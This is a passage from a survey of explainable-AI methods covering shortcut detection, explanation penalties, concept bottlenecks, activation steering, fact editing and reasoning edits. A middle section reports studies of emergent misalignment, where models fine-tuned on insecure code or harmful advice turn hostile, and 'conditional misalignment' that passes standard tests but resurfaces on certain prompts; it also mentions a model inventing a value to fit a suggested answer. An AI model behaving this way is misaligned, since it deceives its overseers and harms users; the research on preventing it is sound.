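Reading heat maps one at a time is slow, so the researchers also wrote a program that groups similar maps across a whole collection. It found four ways in which the classifier recognised horses, two of which relied on the tag. It also showed that a neural network trained on the same photographs was using padding to recognise aeroplanes. Software had added the padding to make the pictures square, and on pictures of aeroplanes it was mostly plain blue. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they went through the maps for all 20 classes by hand.

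A later experiment was much less encouraging. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted the shortcuts themselves, so they knew what a good explanation ought to reveal. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In the training images for one class, they added a hospital tag or a pattern of stripes, or blurred the background. They checked that a network relied on the cue by adding it to new images:

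spurious score = (images that move into the class when the cue is added) / (images without the cue that the network had put in another class)

A score above 0.85 counted as relying on the cue, and a score below 0.1 as ignoring it.

The researchers then measured how similar each heat map was to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, where 1 meant identical. For hand X-rays with a tag, the gradient's maps scored 0.65, so someone who already suspected the tag could find support in them. But the maps also scored 0.56 for normal networks, which ignored the tag. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blur. Even an accurate map might not have helped, since it can highlight the background without showing that the blur is what matters.

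The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed network. Answers ranged from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Help | Sound network, no warning | Flawed network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Flawed network, warning |
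|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Concept scores measure how much a network's output depends on a concept, such as stripes, that the user has defined with example pictures. Only people who had these scores and a warning rejected the flawed network. Without a warning, heat maps lowered the flawed network's rating from 4 to 3 and left the sound network's at 4, so they helped somewhat. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital could easily install a network its engineers rated 3.

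The two sets of results are easier to reconcile when we consider which images people inspect. In the hardest of their tests, Adebayo and colleagues used only images without the cue, so the maps had no tag to highlight. If a fifth of the pictures have a tag, ten randomly chosen maps have an 89% chance of including at least one tagged picture (1 − 0.8^10). If only 1% have it, the chance is about 10%. Sorting the maps for the whole collection, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, makes a rare cue easier to find, though a person still has to recognise it as a shortcut. The debate has continued, and *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts.

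### Two sets of weights that fit equally well

Suppose a network computes a pneumonia score as w1·x1 + w2·x2, where x1 measures cloudiness in the lung and x2 measures the brightness of a scanner label. The correct score is x1. In the training data, x2 always equals x1, so the network's score is (w1 + w2)·x1, and any two weights that add up to 1, such as (0.5, 0.5) or (1, 0), fit perfectly. But on an X-ray with a cloudy lung and no label, where x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the first pair gives a score of 0.5 and the second gives the correct score, 1.

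Both pairs fit the training data equally well, but ordinary training tends to produce the wrong one. If both weights start at zero, every training step changes them by the same amount, because their inputs are identical, so they end at (0.5, 0.5). Many developers also add a penalty on the squares of the weights, which is lower for the wrong pair, since 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 is less than 1² + 0² = 1.

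A person who knows that labels don't cause pneumonia can choose between weights that fit the data equally well. The gradient for x2 is w2, so an explanation would show her that the score depends on the label. If she adds a penalty of λ·w2² to the error, (1, 0) is the only pair that fits the data with no penalty. She could instead add a single training example with x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and a correct score of 1. To fit it, w1 must be 1, and then w2 must be 0. Both corrections lead to the same weights, but the second changes only the data.

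### Penalising the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built such a penalty into the training of neural networks. A person marks the inputs that should not matter, and training minimises

loss = −Σn Σk ynk ln ŷnk + λ1 Σn Σd [ And × ∂/∂xnd (Σk ln ŷnk) ]² + λ2 Σi θi²

Here n is an example, k a possible answer and d an input. y_nk is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, and ŷ_nk is the probability the network assigns to answer k. A_nd is 1 if the person has marked input d of example n as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The first term is the usual error and the last is the usual penalty on the weights θ. The middle term is new, and it grows when a small change in a marked input would change the output.

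The logarithms help to avoid the problem of saturation. With two possible answers, whose probabilities are p = 1/(1 + e^−z) and 1 − p, the derivative of ln p + ln(1 − p) with respect to z is 1 − 2p. At z = 10 this is very close to −1, whereas the gradient of p itself has almost vanished. The penalty therefore still works on a network that is very sure of its answer. (It vanishes at p = 0.5 instead.)

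To test the method, Ross and colleagues put a small grey square in a corner of each picture of a handwritten digit. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training pictures right but only 55% of the test pictures. After the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, the network did about as well as it did on digits without squares (96%).

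Marking pictures takes work, but perhaps less than expected. In another experiment, two different rules fitted a set of small coloured pictures, and the network always learned the same one. Getting it to learn the other rule required marking roughly 1,000 pictures, or 5% of the data. Fifty were enough if every training step included some of the marked pictures.

Choosing λ1 is difficult. Developers normally try several values and keep the one that does best on held-back data, but if those data contain the same shortcut, a network that uses it may score best. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ1 until the first two terms are about the same size.

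The method also has a version for cases where nobody knows which inputs to mark. It trains a network, marks the inputs with the largest gradients, trains a second network that avoids them, and so on. An expert can then compare several accurate networks that work in different ways. On the digits, the second network already avoided the grey squares, although some later ones used them again.

### A plant scientist corrects a network

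In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues turned this kind of correction into a repeated exchange called explanatory interactive learning. The network makes a prediction about a case, and software explains the prediction. A person corrects the answer or marks the parts of the explanation that are wrong. The program turns those marks into either a penalty like Ross's or counterexamples, which are copies of the case with the same label and random values in the marked places.

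The first test used pictures of clothes with misleading squares in the corners. Without correction, the network got 48% of the test pictures right. One counterexample for each training picture raised this to 82%, and three raised it to 85%. The penalty also gave 85%. A program stood in for the user and marked every square correctly, so a real user's corrections would probably help less.

In their more realistic case, a network had to tell healthy pieces of sugar beet leaf from infected ones in images that recorded many wavelengths of light, and it was right 99% of the time. The heat maps showed that it recognised infected samples by the gel underneath the leaf, even when the leaf had visible spots. A plant physiologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a classification, and the researchers penalised the network for Grad-CAM explanations that fell outside the leaf.

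Accuracy fell to 95%, and the maps now highlighted the leaf, often at the diseased spots. The researchers had no test images without the shortcut, so they replaced the background in the existing ones. When they filled it with its own average colour, the corrected network scored 87% and the original 81%. When they used the average colour of the whole image, the corrected network scored 82% and the original 50%, which is no better than guessing. The correction helped in both cases, though it is hard to say by how much.

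The physiologist didn't need to write any code. Her one judgement, applied to every image, changed what the network learned. This gave her more control than the radiologists had in the experiments on decision-making. But the method failed on ordinary colour photographs of the same leaves. The researchers tried many settings and could not make that network ignore the background completely, probably because colour photographs contain less information about the disease.

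A correction can also make a network look worse. When the researchers used the penalty to stop a network from relying on the source tag in horse pictures, its test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the tag was still a useful cue. A manager who saw only the two percentages would probably choose the uncorrected network.

This approach also requires a shortcut that someone can outline. In the NIH chest X-rays, most squares of the image were each enough to identify the hospital, so a mark that covered the whole shortcut would also cover much of the lungs.

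### Removing features from a language model

A biography can reveal a person's gender in almost any sentence, so marking the relevant words would not help much. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) marked features inside the network instead. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender and profession matched perfectly, as x1 and x2 did in the worked example.

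Researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find 67 features that contributed to a classifier's answers. They read texts that activated each feature and judged 55 irrelevant to the task, such as one that promoted words associated with women. They then switched off those 55 features and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

| Classifier | Profession correct | Answer matches gender (50% is ideal) | Profession correct, worst group |
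|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Switched off, then retrained on the same biographies | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The worst group is whichever of the four groups had the lowest accuracy, such as male nurses. Marks and colleagues achieved this improvement without any labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. When they used the balanced data instead of human judgement to choose the 55 features with the most influence on the gender shortcut, the worst group's accuracy reached only 62.9%, so the human judgements were valuable. Individual neurons could not replace the features, because the researchers could interpret almost none of them.

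The experiment used a very small language model and a shortcut that is easy to recognise. The researchers also judged the features themselves, knowing that gender was the problem. They argue that the method doesn't require this knowledge, which is plausible, but a stricter test would have given the features to someone who didn't have it.

*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) tested whether blocking features helps only because it makes a network simpler, using a model that reads medical records. Blocking features related to artefacts in the records improved the model's predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to death made them worse. The benefit therefore depended on which features a person chose to block.

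### Keeping a bad trait from being learned

Unwanted behavior learned in training can extend to subjects far outside the training data. A language model trained further on computer code with hidden security holes may also start to give hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Casademunt and colleagues' concept ablation fine-tuning (2025) tries to prevent it by removing chosen directions from the model's activations during training. If v is the direction of an unwanted concept, scaled to length 1, and h is an activation, the model continues its calculation with

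h′ = h − (h · v) v

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that removing the direction only during training reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in one model and sixfold in another.

The worked example shows why the benefit can last. Removing x2 during training leaves a score of w1·x1, so w1 has to rise to 1, while w2 receives no training signal and stays where it started. If w2 started at 0, the network ends up with weights (1, 0) and is still right when x2 comes back. If w2 started at 0.5, it stays at 0.5 and the network still uses x2, so the method can keep a network from learning a shortcut but won't necessarily remove one that is already there.

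Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, work differently. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a persona vector is a difference between two averages:

v = (average activation when the model shows the trait) − (average activation when it does not)

Developers can start the process with just a description of the trait in ordinary words. They can then check whether training data would push the model along v, or add v to the activations during training. Adding v pushes the model towards the unwanted trait, but it can keep training from building that trait into the weights. Suppose fitting the training data requires an activation of 3 along v, and the model's own activation is 0. If developers add 3, the model fits the data in this respect without any change to its weights. When they stop adding it, the activation returns to 0.

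By the same arithmetic, subtracting 3 during training would make the weights supply 6, leaving the trait stronger afterwards. Drake and Eberstadt found something similar when they trained a model on harmful medical advice. Steering it away from the misaligned persona during training raised the share of misaligned answers from about 24% to 50%, while steering in random directions did not raise it. They offer a different explanation, that the persona was a necessary part of how the model learned this openly harmful material rather than an optional shortcut. Under either explanation, a developer who had correctly identified the bad direction could have made the model worse by steering against it during training.

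Developers often train language models on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder before training to find the concepts that distinguish the better answers from the worse ones. A person then decides which of these concepts the model may learn. The researchers found that training on one widely used collection of these pairs made a model's safeguards easier to bypass through prompting.

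One way to apply the person's decision is to change the reward r. In theory, the best possible result of this kind of training is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

where β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. If β = 1 and a cheerful tone adds 1 to the reward, training multiplies the odds of a cheerful answer by about 2.7 compared with an equally good plain one. Subtracting a measure of cheerfulness from the reward brings this factor back to 1.

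### Corrections that use only better data

In each of these experiments, the same people might have been able to fix the network without an explanation. Training on balanced biographies gave 91.9% accuracy on the worst group, slightly better than the 89.0% that Marks and colleagues reached by removing features. A developer who can collect records of male nurses should probably do that. Removing features is more useful when such records don't exist, or when nobody has realised they are needed.

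*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compared the two approaches directly. Persona vectors and mixing safe examples into the training data each reduced emergent misalignment by about 95% on average. The paper recommends carefully selected safety data as the best current method, although it led to incoherent answers more often than persona vectors did. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) tried to repair models after harmful training, and further training on harmless data also worked better than steering at run time.

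Developers can even leave the examples alone and change only the instructions that come with them. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) added the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training text and removed it after training. The model could then tie the bad behaviour to the instruction instead of adopting it in general, and misalignment fell substantially. When Drake and Eberstadt tried inoculation, misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to zero. But *In-Training Defenses* found only a modest benefit in a model with 7 billion weights, so the method is less dependable than Drake and Eberstadt's result suggests.

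Bhalla and colleagues tested four corrections on the same planted traits, such as overconfidence and excessive formality. Two, steering and a changed reward, can use measurements from inside the network. The other two were an inoculating instruction and removing offending words from the data. All four reduced the traits, and only removing words was clearly less reliable, mainly for traits that affect a whole answer. The instruction worked about as consistently as the methods that use internal measurements.

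Once a developer can name the shortcut, she often has a simple way to correct it. For the pictures of clothes, counterexamples made just by editing the pictures worked as well as the penalty on explanations. Explanations seem to help most at the beginning, by drawing attention to a source tag or a patch of gel that nobody had thought to check. However, Adebayo and colleagues found them least dependable at this step.

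### Checking that the shortcut has gone

A penalty on explanations trains the network to change its explanations, which it could do while still using the shortcut. Suppose the label brightness x2 is always exactly 0 or 1 in the training data. The network could use x2 through a step function that is flat near 0 and 1 and rises only in between. The gradient for x2 would then be zero on every training image, and so would Ross's penalty, even if the score depended only on x2. The gradients alone could not have ruled this out for the handwritten digits, but we know it did not happen because the network was right on test pictures whose grey squares had random shades.

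Heat maps can also suggest that a network uses a shortcut when it doesn't. In the experiment with hospital tags, they often highlighted the tag for networks that ignored it, so a developer might keep trying to remove a shortcut that was already gone.

The spurious score is a better check, and it doesn't require an explanation. The developer adds the word "PORTABLE" to X-rays that lack it and counts how many diagnoses change, before and after retraining. If the count falls from 90 to 4 out of 100, the correction has worked for that word. She should also test the network on X-rays from other hospitals, since it may have switched to another sign of a portable X-ray, such as the position of the patient's arms.

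This is harder with language models, because nobody can list all the situations in which a bad trait might return. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that mixing in harmless data can hide misalignment instead of removing it. The model then behaves well on standard tests but badly when a prompt resembles the harmful training data. Inoculation can leave the same problem. The study did not test persona vectors, so it is unclear whether their 95% reduction would hold on such prompts.

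## Can people change how a network reasons about a case?

A radiologist who has to read an X-ray this afternoon cannot wait for the network to be retrained, so she has to use the weights the developer gave her. But the network computes many intermediate numbers on the way to its answer, and a language model also writes intermediate words. In principle, a person could change either before the network gives its answer.

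Researchers have tried to change how a network reasons about a case by changing named concepts, activations and written reasoning. An explanation may help by showing a person what to change, but it adds little if giving an ordinary instruction or overruling the answer would have worked as well.

### Correcting a named concept

Most image networks have no single number that stands for "blue wing", so a bird watcher who can see that the wing is blue has nothing to correct. A concept bottleneck model does have such numbers. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a network into two parts:

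concepts = g(image)

answer = f(concepts)

The first part, g, estimates each concept from the picture. The second part, f, never receives the picture, only the concepts. Suppose it scores one species with the formula

score = 2 × (blue wing) + 1 × (yellow leg)

and g gives a value of 0.2 for the blue wing and 0.9 for the yellow leg. The score is 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3. If the wing is blue but in shadow, a person can change 0.2 to 1, and the score becomes 2 + 0.9 = 2.9. If a rival species had a score of 2.0 that did not depend on wing colour, the correction changes the network's answer. The value 0.2 both explained the low score and gave the person something to change.

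Koh and colleagues tested such models on two tasks. On knee X-rays, the network estimated ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and used them to grade arthritis from 0 to 3. Its typical error was 0.418, slightly better than an ordinary network's 0.441. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour, the best version misidentified the species 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

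They then corrected the concepts. Replacing two of the ten estimated signs with their true values reduced the typical error on the X-rays from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird network also improved substantially, but only after they corrected several groups of attributes. A program supplied the true values in both tests, so the results show what a person who never made a mistake could achieve. Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist working with such a network might do better than either alone, but they say only studies with people could establish this.

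The way the developer trains the network affects how well corrections work. She can train f on the true concepts, or train both parts together to minimise

loss = (error in the answer) + λ × (sum of the errors in the concepts)

The network whose f had learned from true concepts graded the X-rays best when every concept was corrected, but slightly worse than the others when none were. When λ was only 0.01, training put little weight on getting the concepts right, and replacing the network's estimates with the true values slightly increased its error, so a radiologist's accurate corrections would have made its grades worse.

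Users can't simply instruct these networks, which accept only a picture. The radiologist could still overrule the answer, so correcting a concept is most useful when the concept is easier to judge than the answer. For example, many people can tell that a bird's wing is blue without knowing 200 species. But radiologists assign the knee grade using the same signs that the experiment treats as concepts, so one who had checked all ten would hardly need the network.

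### Information that leaks past the concepts

A concept's value can carry more information than its name suggests, which researchers call leakage. Suppose g gives "blue wing" a value of 0.2 for a bird photographed over water and 0.3 for one photographed over land, when neither bird has a blue wing. Both values are low, so the concept looks accurate. But if f multiplies the value by 20, the background changes the score by 2 points. A person who then sets the value to 1 unintentionally adds 14 or 16 points and erases the information about the background. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage casts doubt on corrections as well as explanations, because a value that predicts a concept may also encode other things.

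De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, demonstrated leakage by replacing the concepts in an earlier method with random words. That method assigns each concept to certain species and looks for it only in pictures of those species. The network was still almost as accurate as an ordinary one, even when it used only one or two words for each prediction. If the label "teapot" appears only on pictures of cardinals, a network that learns to detect "teapot" has learned to detect cardinals. Its explanations would be nonsense, so nobody could sensibly correct them.

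One defence is to limit how many concepts each answer may use. De Santis and colleagues calculate each concept's contribution by multiplying its value by its weight and ignoring the sign. They then count how many of the largest contributions are needed to reach 95% of the total. If the contributions are 6, 3, 0.8 and 0.2, the first two reach 90% and the third brings the total to 98%, so the count is three.

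Their own method, developed at MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan, also changes where the concepts come from. Experts or language models usually choose the concepts in advance, and a network may be unable to learn them from pictures. (For skin lesions, one list written by a language model included "warm to the touch".) The new method takes the concepts from a network that has already learned the task:

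1. A sparse autoencoder separates the network's activations into features.
2. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, names each feature after seeing ten pictures that activate it and ten that don't.
3. GPT-4.1 marks whether the named concept is present in about 1,000 pictures.
4. A new layer learns to predict these marks, and a simple formula learns to predict the answer from the new layer.

The table compares accuracy when answers use five concepts on average.

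| Task | Ordinary network | Best earlier concept method tested | Concepts from the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 76.7% | 69.1% | 73.7% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 64.6% | 72.8% |
| Everyday objects and animals | 76.2% | 62.2% | 72.2% |

The accuracy lost by using concepts has therefore fallen to between three and seven percentage points. In MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions*, De Santis acknowledges that ordinary networks are still more accurate. Leakage also remains a problem. On the bird task, real concepts gave more accurate answers than random words when each answer used three to five, but the two were about equally accurate when each answer used ten or more.

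For one picture of a skin lesion, the network wrongly predicted a common skin cancer because of a high value for "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". When the researchers set that value to zero, the network gave the correct diagnosis. This single example doesn't show how often such corrections work.

A dermatologist would also need to trust the concepts' names. Some concepts for harmless moles referred to skin tone, probably because GPT-4.1 read too much into pictures where the software had highlighted the skin around the mole. Someone who corrected "skin tone" would be changing a number that stood for something else.

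It is also hard to find out how the network arrives at a concept's value. A pneumonia network could estimate "cloudy lung" partly from the word "PORTABLE" on the X-ray, and the explanation would include only the lung. Koh and colleagues tested a similar problem with bird photos. Each species had its own kind of background in training, and the backgrounds were shuffled in the test. The concept networks were wrong about 48% of the time, compared with 63% for an ordinary network, so the concepts reduced the reliance on backgrounds but the error rate was still high.

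### Steering a language model

An engineer can also change a language model's activations directly, even if its makers did not build in any named concepts. Steering adds a direction v to the activations h while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets how much of v the engineer adds. Training with persona vectors uses the same operation, but here the weights don't change, and the effect ends when the engineer stops adding v. The direction v can come from a sparse autoencoder feature or, like a persona vector, from the difference between two averages.

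Steering one concept can also affect others. In the earlier example of a layer with two neurons, snow was (1, 0), trees (0, 1) and houses (0.6, 0.8). Adding the houses direction to an activation for snow gives (1.6, 0.8). This raises the second neuron, which stands for trees, from 0 to 0.8, although the engineer meant to add only houses.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with simply asking. They took 500 concepts and two small Google models, and tried to make the models bring each concept into their answers to unrelated instructions. A language model graded every answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score was

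score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with grades of 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5, but an answer with any grade of 0 scores 0 overall. An answer that talks about the Golden Gate Bridge and ignores the question therefore scores 0.

| Method | Smaller model | Larger model | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.698 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| Further training of a few extra weights (LoRA) | 0.637 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
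| Direction trained on labelled examples to detect and steer | 0.633 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.297 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.177 | 0.191 | 0.165 |

(Each model's column covers one layer, and the average also includes a second layer from each model.) The written instruction did best, and its lead was much bigger on the larger model. Wu and colleagues had also helped steering by trying 14 strengths for each concept on half of the instructions and using the best one on the rest.

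With every steering method, the models followed their instructions less well as the steering strength increased. When steering was applied in the earlier layers, too much strength also made the concept itself begin to fade from the answers.

Very strong steering can also produce the desired change for the wrong reason. *VERS* (2026) steers a reasoning model by editing a written description of its activations. To test single edits, the researchers picked points just before the model wrote a paragraph beginning with "Wait". Without an edit, 96.5% of continuations from these points opened by expressing doubt, compared with 8.8% from ordinary points. As a control, they also added random directions of the same length. They kept the strength low because, at higher strengths, even the random directions suppressed doubt. Without that control, an engineer could easily believe that the meaning of her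 edit had caused a change that any large disturbance would have caused.

*AxBench* also shows that a method can detect a concept well but steer poorly. A linear probe, which classifies activations with a weighted sum, detected the concepts with an average AUC of 0.94, among the best results. Steering along the probe's direction scored only 0.098. Choosing sparse autoencoder features by how well they detected a concept did not improve steering either.

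### Are sparse autoencoders useful for control?

The low scores in *AxBench* added to doubts about sparse autoencoders. In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders were worse than linear probes at recognising harmful intent in prompts unlike the training examples. Partly because of this result, the team made basic research on them a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found that simpler methods could match sparse autoencoders at detecting shortcuts and poor-quality data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe being misled several times by promising results, where the apparent advantage of sparse autoencoders disappeared after a careful search for a good simple method.

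These experiments tested detection, so they are only indirect evidence about steering. The direct evidence is also less one-sided than the table suggests. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels for the features were often shallow and probably lowered the autoencoders' scores. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to select and label features, and came close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark, though LoRA scored below a written instruction. Wu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which sparse autoencoders gave the best available trade-off for stopping a model from using regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, in its code.

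Other work from 2026 suggests why results vary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although the designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. An engineer who relied on such an autoencoder might find no feature for the concept she wanted to change. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reports that its researchers and colleagues in San Diego have combined sparse autoencoders with concept bottlenecks, so that a model has both discovered and predefined concepts. According to the laboratory, they found that this improved interpretability and steering.

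Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders may be poor tools for acting on known concepts but good tools for discovering unknown ones. An engineer who can name a concept can usually put it in an instruction, so a feature is more useful to her if it reveals a concept she would not have thought to mention.

Steering might still be the better choice where instructions fail. A user can sometimes get a model to ignore its written instructions, but cannot remove a direction the developer adds to the activations. *AxBench* did not test models against hostile users, so its results don't show whether steering works better in such cases.

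### Where a fact is stored and where to change it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an engineer who wants to correct a fact in a language model should first find out where the model stores it. The test used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. Unlike steering, the edits changed the model's weights, so they would affect later cases too.

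To locate a fact, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. After random noise had scrambled the name "Space Needle", the probability was 0.001. The researchers then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the probability came back:

tracing effect = (p restored − p scrambled) / (p original − p scrambled)

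If restoring some layers brought the probability back to 0.462, the tracing effect would be 0.461/0.922 = 0.5, and those layers would appear to carry much of the fact.

Next, they edited one layer's weights to make the model give a false answer, for instance that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

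edit success = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

Tracing was a poor guide to where to edit, because edits did not generally work better in layers with a larger tracing effect. In layer 6, the usual choice for this editing method, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

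The edits had an average success above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other aims, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what the model has stored in others. Suppose each layer adds something to the score of each possible answer, and layer 17 adds 5 to "Spain". An engineer who makes layer 6 add 8 to "Sweden" changes the answer without removing the fact stored in layer 17. Real layers depend on one another more than this, which is why the researchers still find the result puzzling. They tested only short factual sentences on two fairly small models, so other kinds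 of knowledge might behave differently.

The tracing results could be perfectly faithful and still not help an editor choose where to edit, because tracing measures which activations carry a fact, not which weights can change the answer. The editor can find those weights by trying several layers. A user who only wants the model to use a different fact in one conversation can state it in the prompt.

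### Editing written reasoning

A chain of thought can be edited by anyone who can read it. *AI Chains* (2021), an early version of the idea, split a task into a series of prompts so that people could correct each step's output before the next step used it. Participants in its user study felt that this helped them think through the task, rating it 6.0 on average compared with 4.5 for a single prompt. They also made more small corrections by hand, whereas with a single prompt they often just reran the model, hoping for a better result.

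Reasoning models normally write the whole chain of reasoning without pausing, so the user has to correct it afterwards. In *Co-CoT* (2025), the user does this by sending an ordinary message. She might ask the model to replace step 2, "X implies Y", with "X leads to Z", and the model then redoes steps 3 and 4.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Interaction*, compared messages like this with direct editing of the model's reasoning. They observed that a model may acknowledge a mistake in reply to a message and then repeat it. Direct editing had a similar problem at first. When the model received its old reasoning with one step corrected, it sometimes reproduced the wrong steps that had followed.

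Their program therefore marks the corrected words for emphasis, hides numbers elsewhere in the text, and deletes most of what came after the correction. Another language model then condenses the result, and the program sends the condensed text with the original question as a new prompt. The table shows the share of 20,000 difficult science and mathematics questions that the model had answered correctly after each round of correction.

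| Rounds of correction | Follow-up messages | Edited reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| 1 | 65.2% | 74.9% |
| 2 | 72.9% | 79.3% |
| 3 | 78.7% | 81.5% |
| 4 | 80.4% | 86.7% |

One round of editing corrected about 45% of the wrong answers, compared with about 24% for one round of messages. Editing's advantage was much smaller for a weaker model with 7 billion weights, which scored 41.8% on a set of exam questions with pictures after one round of editing and 40.6% after one message.

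Most of the edits came from a program that had the correct solutions. Zhou and colleagues compared the program with university students on 200 of the hardest questions. Within one round, the students got the model to a correct answer on 10 questions and the program on none. Within four rounds, the students had succeeded on 172 and the program on 150. The program was a reasonable stand-in for capable students, but this check did not compare the students' edits with messages from the same students.

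The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of editing. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the editable reasoning with the conversation history, the rate of successful corrections fell by about 11%. When they kept the editing but left out the text processing, it fell by about 23%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving the model a new prompt without its old mistakes. Users could do some of this themselves by starting a new conversation, restating the question and including the corrected step.

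The written reasoning still helped, because it showed the user which step to correct. If she had seen only a wrong final answer, she could have told the model little more than that it was wrong. The reasoning can help in this way even if it doesn't faithfully describe how the model reached its first answer. When Claude invented a cosine of 0.8 to fit a suggested answer, a user who knew the true cosine could have supplied it, and the model would probably have multiplied that by 5 instead. Changing a step may have no effect on easy questions, where the answer depends less on the written steps.

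Users must also be able to recognise a wrong step to correct it. Zhou and colleagues warn that a model may follow a mistaken correction as readily as a valid one and write a justification for the result. A doctor who replaces a sound step with an unsound one could get a wrong diagnosis, with reasoning that supports her mistake.

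## Does an explanation give the person judged any power?

A doctor can reject a network's diagnosis and a developer can retrain the network, but an applicant refused a loan can do neither. To get a different result, she has to change something about her case, show that the lender made a mistake, or persuade someone with authority to look again. Researchers call such steps "recourse".

### The smallest change that would have altered the decision

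An attribution divides a score among the inputs, which doesn't tell an applicant what to do next. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed instead giving people counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change to the facts that would have altered the decision, or the "closest possible world" in which the applicant gets the loan. They wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and alter future decisions.

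Suppose a lender uses the formula

score = 0.02 × income in thousands + 0.1 × years in job − 0.3 × missed payments

and approves anyone who scores at least 1.0. An applicant with an income of 40,000, three years in her job and one missed payment scores 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.8, so the lender refuses her. With an income of 50,000 she would have scored 1.0. Five years in the job would also have brought her to 1.0, and a clean payment record would have brought her to 1.1. All three counterfactuals are true.

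A neural network has no short formula to rearrange, so a program searches for a changed case x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − target)² + Σi |x′i − xi| / si

The first term is small when the new score is close to the target, and λ sets its weight. The second term measures how far the new case is from the real one. Dividing by si, the typical spread of input i among applicants, puts inputs measured in years and in thousands of euros on a common scale.

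Which change is smallest therefore depends on the other applicants. If their incomes typically vary by 20,000 and their time in a job by five years, the extra 10,000 in income counts as 10/20 = 0.5 and the two extra years count as 2/5 = 0.4, so the program recommends staying in the job. If their time in a job typically varies by only two years, the two extra years count as 2/2 = 1, and the program recommends that the same applicant earn more instead.

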